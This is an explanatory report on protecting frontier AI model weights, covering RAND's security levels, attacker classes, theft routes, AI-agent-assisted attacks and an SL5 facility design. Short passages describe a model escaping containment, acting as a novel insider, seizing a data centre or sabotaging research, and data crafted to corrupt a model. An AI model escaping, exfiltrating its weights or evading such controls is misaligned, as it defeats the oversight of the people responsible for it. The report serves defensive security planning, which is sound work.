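# Security levels for frontier AI: protecting model weights and the facilities that train them

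## What do the five security levels measure?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which developers store as files. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without going through its developer. Security for frontier AI largely means keeping the weights inside the systems meant to hold them. The usual measure of this security is a scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024).

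### The file and its copies

Weights attract so much attention because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development. RAND cited estimates that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU is a chip, or accelerator, used to train and run models), with a reported training cost of $78 million, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures date from 2023 and 2024, but reproducing a model still requires the computing power to train it, the training data and the developers' methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run them. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the file itself, and RAND then put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

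Anyone who steals a weight file therefore has a working capability at once, with no further research, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, points out. The thief can also retrain the model. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, noted in the talk *Security* that thieves can remove the safety training a developer added before release. No one can recall a leaked copy. By 2024 RAND had already counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

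The focus on weights also has a practical reason. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, whereas the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. Exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems that hold it, is easier to notice or block when there is that much data. Defenders can monitor and cap egress, the data leaving those systems. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the raw file, so a company can give them an interface that answers queries without exposing the weights.

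Model weights are harder to protect because developers seldom keep just one copy, and a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND lists five environments that need protection: the cluster where the model trains, the research systems where staff modify it, the servers that run it for the company's own use, the servers that answer paying customers, and sometimes the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently. Backups add more copies. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, and expected developers to move them back into data centres. An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, can protect a copy in storage, but a server that answers customers over the internet cannot have one.

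### Five classes of attacker

To build its scale, RAND first sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and described each by the people, time and money behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
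| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; for insiders, few resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
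| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies and physical intruders | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

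The classes describe operations, and one actor can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The threat to a laboratory therefore depends less on whether a powerful state is interested in it than on how high a priority it is for that state, because an OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

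The budgets cover only the specific operation. States develop break-in tools once and use them many times, so RAND warns against judging a system by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch. An unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one can use it for far less.

OC3 includes both criminal gangs and insiders, people who have legitimate access and misuse it. The two have little in common as attackers, but RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures themselves only partly overlap. The definition of SL2 therefore doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

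### What a level claims

Each security level answers to the attacker class with the same number. In RAND's wording:

- SL1 is a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts".
- SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts".
- SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats".
- SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions".
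- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

Each level is defined by a prediction about which attackers would probably fail, so hedges such as "likely" and "most" are part of the definition. Stopping most attacks gives less protection than it seems to when attackers can try again. Suppose a defence stops nine out of ten standard state operations (an invented figure). If twenty independent operations target it, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. RAND makes the same general point about its own estimates of attackers' abilities, which concern a single operation. The SL5 definition is hedged further, describing what someone could plausibly claim a system can do rather than what it can likely do.

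Along with the definitions, RAND published a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures it thought were probably the minimum. RAND says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expects a good system to differ from them in places, but people often treat them as the levels themselves. A company could implement every measure on a list and still be breached by an attacker its level is supposed to stop. This could happen to an otherwise excellent system if the company forgot a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

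The benchmarks rest on expert judgement, not on test attacks against facilities built to each level. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields, compiled 38 methods of gaining access to weights, and collected the experts' estimates of how feasible each method was for each attacker class, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation.

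How far this judgement can be relied on depends on the level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence will not easily settle the disagreement, because the most capable attackers hide their work. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

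RAND's design limits what a level covers in three ways. First, a level applies to an asset, not to a whole company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made this explicit by adding a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model. A developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Second, RAND assumed a foreign thief working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use state power against it has a much harder task than its level implies. Third, the scale doesn't specify which level a given model needs, which depends on what the model can do in the wrong hands.

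### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

In this field, "containment" can mean preventing people from stealing a model or preventing the model from escaping. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a public commitment to match precautions to a model's capabilities, includes both under "containment risks", the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. Its examples are a malicious actor stealing a model and using it to produce weapons of mass destruction, and a model escaping while the company is using it internally.

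Preventing people from stealing a model and preventing the model from copying files out can require different controls. RAND's benchmark for SL2 calls for data-centre guards who admit only authorised people, and such a guard can stop a burglar from walking off with a server. But the guard can't stop a model on that server from copying files to a machine elsewhere if it has been given a network connection and a valid password to write software for the company. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet, may confine the model but won't stop a technician from leaving with files on a spare drive. Some controls serve both aims, such as an egress limit, which slows a bulk transfer whether a person or a model started it.

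RAND's attacker classes describe human operations with staff and budgets, and none covers an AI model acting on its own. Strictly speaking, then, an SL4 rating does not guarantee that the model inside cannot get out. Thiergart proposes to close this gap by treating AI systems as a new type of insider, one whose methods security teams have not met before. This is sensible, since a model working as an agent has legitimate access, and many restrictions on staff would apply to it too. A model could also take control of the data centre without exfiltrating its weights. Thiergart doubts that any design could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and argues for strong containment as a way to gain time.

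### The comparison with biosafety levels

Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASL) "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels (BSL) that US laboratories use, and the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used AI Safety Level Standards. *The Current Regulatory Environment*, a 2009 National Academies review of US rules for dangerous pathogens, describes four biosafety levels. BSL-1 is for agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. BSL-2 is for agents that spread through punctures, swallowing or contact with mucous membranes. BSL-3 is for agents that can travel through the air and may cause serious or lethal infection. BSL-4 is for agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, may spread through the air and have no available treatment or vaccine.

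The order of reasoning carries over, since the danger a model poses is established first and the precautions are set to match. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2, which required protection against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 would begin when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. At that level, non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be unable to do so without significant expense. An ASL is therefore based on how dangerous the model is, while an SL is based on how capable the attacker is. The two are complementary, and RAND meant its levels partly as a blueprint for company policies that had promised security in proportion to risk but had not yet specified the measures.

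The comparison fails on theft, because biosafety levels are meant to prevent accidents and carry "no inherent security requirements", as the National Academies put it. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current version of the manual behind them, is advisory and focuses on assessing the risks of particular laboratory work. Separate rules guard against the theft of pathogens, and among other things require an FBI background check for anyone with access to the listed agents. The first US law on the subject, in 1996, followed an attempt by a scientist with white-supremacist ties to obtain plague bacteria, and anthrax attacks came in 2001. The US health department, HHS, uses "biosecurity" for protection against loss, theft and misuse, and "biocontainment" for the prevention of accidental release, two aims that the word "containment" blurs in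 AI. RAND's scale measures the equivalent of biosecurity, so an SL4 data centre is not the counterpart of a BSL-4 laboratory.

A second difference, which Anthropic itself pointed out, is that the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens that scientists can study, whereas the higher AI levels concern systems that nobody had built when the company wrote the policy. Anthropic therefore put off writing the requirements for ASL-4 and above.

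The analogy holds better for copying, however, because pathogens can also be stolen without anything appearing to be missing. The National Research Council explains in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) that microbes replicate, so a thief can take an undetectable trace from a single tube and grow large volumes from it within hours or a day, while the number of tubes stays the same. The council concluded that counting vials gives false security, and recommended that laboratories record who has access to which material, and when. Weights need the same kind of record, because the original file is still in place after a theft.

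## How could model weights be stolen, and by whom?

A thief can steal a weight file by attacking the software around it, the people who look after it, the building that houses it or the companies that supply these. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 such routes in nine categories. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The vast majority of the routes have already worked, usually against organisations other than AI developers.

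### The nine categories

**Running unauthorised code** means making a computer carry out an attacker's commands, usually through a flaw in its software. The four routes here differ in how widely known the flaw is. The easiest flaws to use are those the maker has fixed but the computer's owner hasn't patched. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The hardest flaws to obtain are zero-days, which the maker doesn't yet know about. In 2024 RAND estimated that a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. States can collect them in bulk, and RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find a new flaw to tell the government before they tell the company responsible.

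**Stolen credentials**, such as passwords and encryption keys, let an intruder in as a legitimate user. In 2012 hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had itself been breached. RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few administrators or legal staff emergency access to almost everything, sometimes including all the encryption keys.

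**Undermining access control** means attacking the system that checks credentials. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that certified the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians, regardless of how strong their passwords were.

Attackers can **bypass the main defences** when a company has left another way in, such as a wrong setting, a forgotten copy or a neglected login page. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token covered more files than they intended. A frontier model's weights would fit in a leak of that size.

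**AI-specific attacks** include five routes. Some target the software that trains and serves models. RAND considers this software less secure than ordinary software because the field is young and moves fast. Attackers have used flaws in Ray, a framework common among leading AI companies, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power. Attackers may also use a model's answers to try to reconstruct its weights or train an imitation (distillation).

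**Reaching isolated networks and hidden signals** covers attacks that remain possible after a company disconnects a system from the internet. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had crossed air gaps over 15 years, all through USB devices and all with suspected links to states. Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside occurred about 300 times a year on Secret and Top Secret networks. The category also includes wiretaps and side channels, such as the electromagnetic emissions that TEMPEST standards address. Many experts think side channels carry too little data to leak a whole weight file, but they could leak the key that decrypts one.

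Attackers can gain **physical access** by seven routes, from walking into a server room to a military takeover. Thieves posing as night cleaners once planted keystroke recorders on computers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Attackers can also avoid the data centre and target laptops that employees take home, leave in hotel rooms or carry through airports where a foreign state's officials can inspect them.

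**Supply chain attacks** start with a company's suppliers. Attackers tampered with software from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management tools, and affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments, including the Pentagon. Many AI developers buy hardware or software from those three companies.

**Human intelligence** covers bribery, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, and gaining influence over the company. The US Justice Department has accused the Chinese company Huawei of using legitimate business with American firms to steal trade secrets. Individual recruits have also done great damage inside intelligence agencies, and RAND thinks many people overestimate how hard recruitment is. A recruiter can lie about who is asking and why, so an employee who would never knowingly help a foreign government might help someone who claims to want more openness in AI,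 or slower progress.

### The estimated chances of success

Each step on RAND's five-point feasibility scale covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. With scores converted into percentages, five of the 38 routes illustrate how differently the chances rise from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5).

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
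|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network digitally | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

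These percentages estimate the chance that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing them. The thief may need several more steps to get the file out. An amateur who tries to trick the staff, for example, has a roughly even chance of gaining a useful foothold. The estimates also assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security, the lowest level, so most of them overstate the risk to a well-defended laboratory. The exceptions are the figures for attacks on a particular defence, such as an air gap, which assume that the defence is in place.

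Each score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to use the route. A military takeover scores up to 20 per cent for OC4 and 20 to 40 per cent for OC5, although RAND thinks that states and exceptionally large criminal organisations would not find it very difficult. The enormous cost and likely retaliation deter them. This score could rise quickly if a government came to regard a model as decisive for its security, even if the government's abilities did not change.

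RAND refined the experts' ratings by asking them to correct provisional scores and then holding workshops with them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND discarded ratings that known cases contradicted. Some experts gave ranges or remarks that could not be averaged, so RAND used what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The table therefore has no margins of error, and a middling score can reflect either broad agreement or a wide split.

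RAND reports that the experts mostly agreed about software flaws and passwords, and about the three weaker classes of attacker. Their answers varied widely on side channels, physical attacks, suppliers and spies, and on what states can do. RAND also warned that the scores may be too low, because nobody can rate a method that only its inventors know about.

### Why one weak route is enough

Attackers can look for the worst-defended route to the weights. Suppose a system has ten separate routes. Nine each give an intruder a 1 per cent chance of success, and the tenth, through a backup server that nobody monitors, gives a 60 per cent chance. If the outcomes are independent, an intruder who tries all ten succeeds about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.4). If the company spent its whole security budget on completely closing the nine well-defended routes, the intruder's chance would fall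 only to 60 per cent. Bringing the backup server up to the standard of the other nine would cut it to just under 10 per cent.

A security level is a prediction of which attackers would fail, so the company in this example can't claim a level that covers anyone who could use the backup server, however strong the rest of the system is.

Along a single path, however, each extra barrier lowers a thief's chance of success. A thief who must pass three barriers, with a 50% chance at each, gets through one time in eight. This assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is less likely when the thief has a large stock of zero-days. RAND argues that defending against someone with fifty zero-days is a different problem from defending against someone with two, because the larger stock may also defeat the monitoring software and the backup defences.

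Skilled attackers also combine categories of attack. Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days. RAND also cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers broke into five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the enrichment plant at Natanz. A review of the plant's software alone would not have revealed most of that operation.

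### What AI agents change

AI agents can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer with little supervision. Since 2024, they have made some of the skills that RAND's attacker classes are based on much easier to acquire.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. In an earlier RAND study, participants had up to eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models that were publicly available by April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour,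 for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

An OC1 attacker has $1,000 and several days, so these attacks were well within an amateur's means. But nobody was defending the target systems during the attacks. A competent security team would have watched for the intruder, cut off its connections and repaired flaws. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, an effect that tests of attack alone cannot measure.

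Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic believes was based in Changsha, China, included two undergraduates. It set up agents to search for flaws in security and network products around the clock, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies.

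This case bears on RAND's table because, at 2024 market prices, one zero-day cost more than an OC1 budget and would have used up an entire OC2 budget. RAND had marked seven of its 38 routes as likely to change very rapidly (the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password guessing), but finding zero-days was not among them. The Changsha group was more than a pair of novices, though. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, and Anthropic calls the group's work a sustained espionage operation.

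In a second case, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used agents paid for through stolen accounts to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from another platform. Anthropic also reports that criminals it links to the ShinyHunters group, known for stealing data and demanding ransom, used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

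Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its cases show individuals and small groups running campaigns that would once have needed a larger team, but they are weaker evidence that these attackers can now do everything a state can. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and says they are not typical, and nobody can observe what the attackers would have managed without AI. Probably few of the victims had defences designed to stop a state.

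States are using the same tools. One actor in Anthropic's report, whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage, had agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI may therefore be making attackers at every level more capable, including those at OC4 and OC5.

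### Whether the classes still hold

How AI agents affect the security levels depends on how one reads the classes. RAND defines each class by comparison with a human team, so OC3 covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of ten experienced professionals with $1 million. On a strict reading, an amateur whose agents do the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation, so many more people can now meet the same definition.

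If the budgets are instead taken literally, a system's security level can fall even if the system doesn't change. An attacker with $10,000 can do more now than in 2024, so a system built to stop OC2 attackers then may no longer stop them. A laboratory that reports its level by counting the measures on RAND's 2024 list would not notice the drop.

The strict reading is more useful because it focuses on what an attacker can do. It is still flawed, because RAND assumed a single scale on which each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and AI agents improve some abilities far more than others. They can search for software flaws, write convincing messages and sort through stolen data, but they cannot give a small group the legal power to tap a cable, border officials who can seize a laptop, or an employee placed in a company years ago. Such a group may attack software as well as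 a criminal syndicate does and still have only an amateur's access to buildings and staff.

Many physical and human routes still require substantial resources, so laboratories should worry most about digital attacks when low-resource attackers use AI. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human intelligence threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

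Agents also make attacks easier to repeat. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic had previously linked to thefts from hotel-booking and financial companies, used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Defences that stop most single attempts offer less protection when an attacker can easily make many. A developer that wants to claim SL3 today should test its systems against skilled people directing many agents, and repeat the tests whenever the agents improve.

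### The public record of stolen weights

In 2024, RAND cited many real attacks besides the Meta and Mistral leaks, but none in which an intruder broke into a frontier developer and copied a complete set of weights. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies in 2026 had the related aim of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker stole keys from an AI vendor and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, but all of them failed. Anthropic says the attacker never broke into its own systems.

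We can't tell much about how many thefts have taken place from the short list of known cases, because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. For example, a Chinese group acquired a flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting and used it for at least four years before it came to light. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

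A lack of reports is fair evidence that activists or extortionists have not stolen a model, but poor evidence that an intelligence agency has not, because an agency would have every reason to run its copy in secret. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent belief that a state has stolen a certain model, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the belief only to about 26 per cent. For a thief who would probably post the file online or demand a ransom, the chance of publicity might be 90 per cent, and hearing nothing would lower the same starting belief to about 4 per cent.

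## What would each level require of a data centre?

A developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights, so it has to make them difficult to copy. At SL1 and SL2, a developer can rent ordinary cloud space and meet most of the requirements through settings and staff rules. SL3 requires dedicated machines and changes how researchers use a model. SL4 depends on specialised hardware, and the leading designs for SL5 start with the design of the building.

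### From SL1 to SL4

Each of RAND's benchmarks includes every measure from the levels below it. The table lists the main measures each level adds for the weights and the site.

| Level | Where the weights are | How staff reach them | The site | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in the cloud, encrypted | Access for relevant groups, with a log | Ordinary cloud data centre | No set number |
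| SL2 | On servers only, with stray copies blocked or regularly searched for | Physical security keys, with every sensitive interaction logged | Guards, visitor log | No set number |
| SL3 | In a few central locations, on dedicated machines | Only through interfaces that resist copying | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path, regular sweeps | Two |
| SL4 | In isolated storage with hardware limits on output | Through specialised hardware | More guards, no personal devices nearby, basic TEMPEST protection | Four |
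| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | Under supervision, for everyone | Protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence | Eight |

An SL1 developer encrypts the weights and restricts access to the staff who need it. It installs software updates on company devices within two weeks, or within a month in difficult cases, and checks its security for weaknesses at least once a year. The security team can be a single person. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy security products rather than write their own, because an in-house system is more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

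SL2 mostly means applying good ordinary security everywhere. The biggest change for the weights is that they move from laptops to servers, and the company either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. Many later controls depend on this step, because the company can't restrict access to copies it doesn't know about. Staff who work with the weights, or with code that can read them, must identify themselves with a physical security key, and do so again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. An outside firm must also try to break in before the company considers the system secure. The building matters little at this level. SL2 requires guards, but RAND accepts any standard cloud provider's data centre as meeting that requirement.

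SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and it changes researchers' daily work. An authorised researcher may still be able to open the weight file at SL2, but nobody can read it directly at SL3, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests several ways to work under this restriction.

One measure is to give staff a few narrow functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For everyday use, a function takes in text and returns text. For fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, one function runs a researcher's input forward through the model and another passes the error signal back. Such functions are hard to design. A function that returns a single weight by its position may look harmless, but an engineer could copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

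A company can instead let researchers run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data comes out. It can also put the computer in a closed room, disconnect it from every network, disable its ports and stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. The closed room works as long as people can carry very little out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for research that needs the most freedom, but costly and hard to scale.

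SL3 is also the first level with requirements that an ordinary cloud contract may not meet. Machines that hold weights or encryption keys can't be shared with other customers, or with the company's own less secure applications. Every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Guards must search the premises for intruders about once an hour, and a more thorough search for hidden devices is required about once a month. Making another full copy of the weights, for instance to open a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

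The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Good interfaces reduce this disagreement, because a researcher who can only send queries to a model is much less dangerous than one who can read the weights file. RAND has since developed SL3 into a separate standard. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre in the programme for a July workshop on AI data centres.

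At SL4 the attackers are state agencies with large stocks of unknown software flaws. RAND therefore no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. Limits on output and the connections between the weight store and everything else have to be built into hardware. Where confidential computing is available, the company uses it to keep data encrypted in memory. It audits the source code that runs on its hardware, vets its investors and has its own testers try to steal the weights. RAND warns that some of this may require a different data-centre layout, so a developer that starts at SL3 can't assume it will reach SL4 by adding equipment to the same halls.

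The number of independent security layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5. Making the layers independent is the difficult part, because two firewalls that run the same software count as one layer against an attacker who knows a flaw in it. RAND found that experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. They also agreed more on which measures belong on the lists than on which ones contribute most to security. A company that can implement only half of a list therefore gets little guidance on which half to choose.

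### An SL5 facility without customers

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 required weights to sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, "except for production use", which means serving customers. RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products, and recommended developing a new kind of sealed device that would hold a model and answer queries without releasing the weights.

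The most detailed plan for an SL5 facility, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by not serving outside customers. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit industry group, and is meant mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Such a laboratory would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it could keep its best model off the internet. The network in the design has no publicly accessible parts. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need a different design or would have to accept a lower level of security.

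The draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce. The complete version will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 baseline, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the standard for cloud providers that work with secret information. A company could therefore implement all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5.

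Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Their involvement gives the draft some practical authority, although they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Like RAND's lists, the draft is based on expert opinion rather than on attacks against a finished site.

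### The network and the weight enclaves

The design has two nested parts. The laboratory does its research in the outer part, which Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network. This network is air-gapped but can span several sites, including data centres in different regions and an office in a city such as San Francisco, connected by encrypted links.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain only the systems that have to read the weights directly. These systems train, run or fine-tune the model, or examine its internal workings. Each enclave must fit within one physical facility. A company may have several enclaves at different sites, but may not connect them directly over a network. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by a trusted courier.

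Researchers write changes to the training code in the outer network. The code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters the enclave, where machines run only signed code. Nobody can type commands into a live programming session inside the enclave, although many researchers like to work that way. The outer network has looser rules, and any experiments that the protected model proposes and writes run there, in confined environments with few privileges, away from the weights.

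New training data and other outside material first enter a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. There, automated tools look for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the tools flag, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available tools can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's material, so the air gap does not stop attacks that arrive inside the data.

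The enclaves would restrict a misaligned model as well as a human thief, but this version of the draft has no controls specifically for a model that tries to escape or sabotage research.

### The building

Thiergart and colleagues divide each site into red zones and black zones, terms they take from US practice for classified facilities. A red zone is a hardened area, and every system with a network path to protected information must be inside one. Systems in a black zone have no such path. The two zones can share a building as long as their networks are completely separate.

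This rule applies well beyond the server halls. An office in San Francisco with a terminal on the SL5 Network has to be a red zone too, because the terminal has a path to protected information even if it can't read the weights. Researchers there would work without wireless devices, cameras or video calls. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest staff clearance would need a constant escort.

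The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound, so that nobody outside can overhear a conversation. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires one, in which case it must not open and must block radio signals and any view inside. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not weaken the barrier where they pass through it. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another.

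Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if it is not. A running AI cluster can't be locked in a container, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply to the server halls. In practice, operators would have to station guards on the site or very close to it, which could be expensive in the remote places where cheap land and power are easiest to find.

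TEMPEST protection deals with leaks that need no network connection. Working electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals, and their changing demand for power leaves traces on the supply line. An eavesdropper with the right equipment can sometimes recover information from either. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around the red zone and dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply. Everything inside must use wired connections. Inside the enclaves, the racks that process protected models get a second shield, built to an NSA specification. Shielding matters even though these signals carry little data, because a decryption key is small enough that it could leak through them.

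Cables that leave a red zone also need protection. Traffic from a weight enclave must run through hardened conduit or lines with alarms, even if it is already encrypted. This is stricter than the usual rule for classified rooms, which requires such protection only for unencrypted traffic. Traffic between distant sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, which must come from different suppliers so that an attacker who has found or planted a flaw in one supplier's product still has to defeat the other. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two".

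### A training run across two sites

The physical layout affects training most seriously. Developers may want to spread one training run over several data centres, for example because no single site has enough power or chips. Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how the draft's rules would affect such a run.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Suppose two sites each hold a full copy and train it on different data. After every training step, each site has a list of proposed corrections, called gradients, with one number for each weight. The sites exchange their lists, average them and apply the same update, which keeps the two copies identical. At two bytes per number, each exchange sends about two terabytes in each direction. If the run has 100,000 steps and each takes one minute, it lasts about 69 days, and the link between the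 sites must carry roughly 270 gigabits per second each way.

Under the rules of Thiergart and colleagues, sites A and B are separate weight enclaves, so they can't have a direct link. Gradients sent through the outer network would be subject to the cap on outgoing data. The draft sets no figure for the cap, but in RAND's example for SL3, no more than 1 per cent of the size of the weights could leave in a year. At that rate, a single exchange would take 100 years, and still a year if engineers compressed the gradients a hundredfold.

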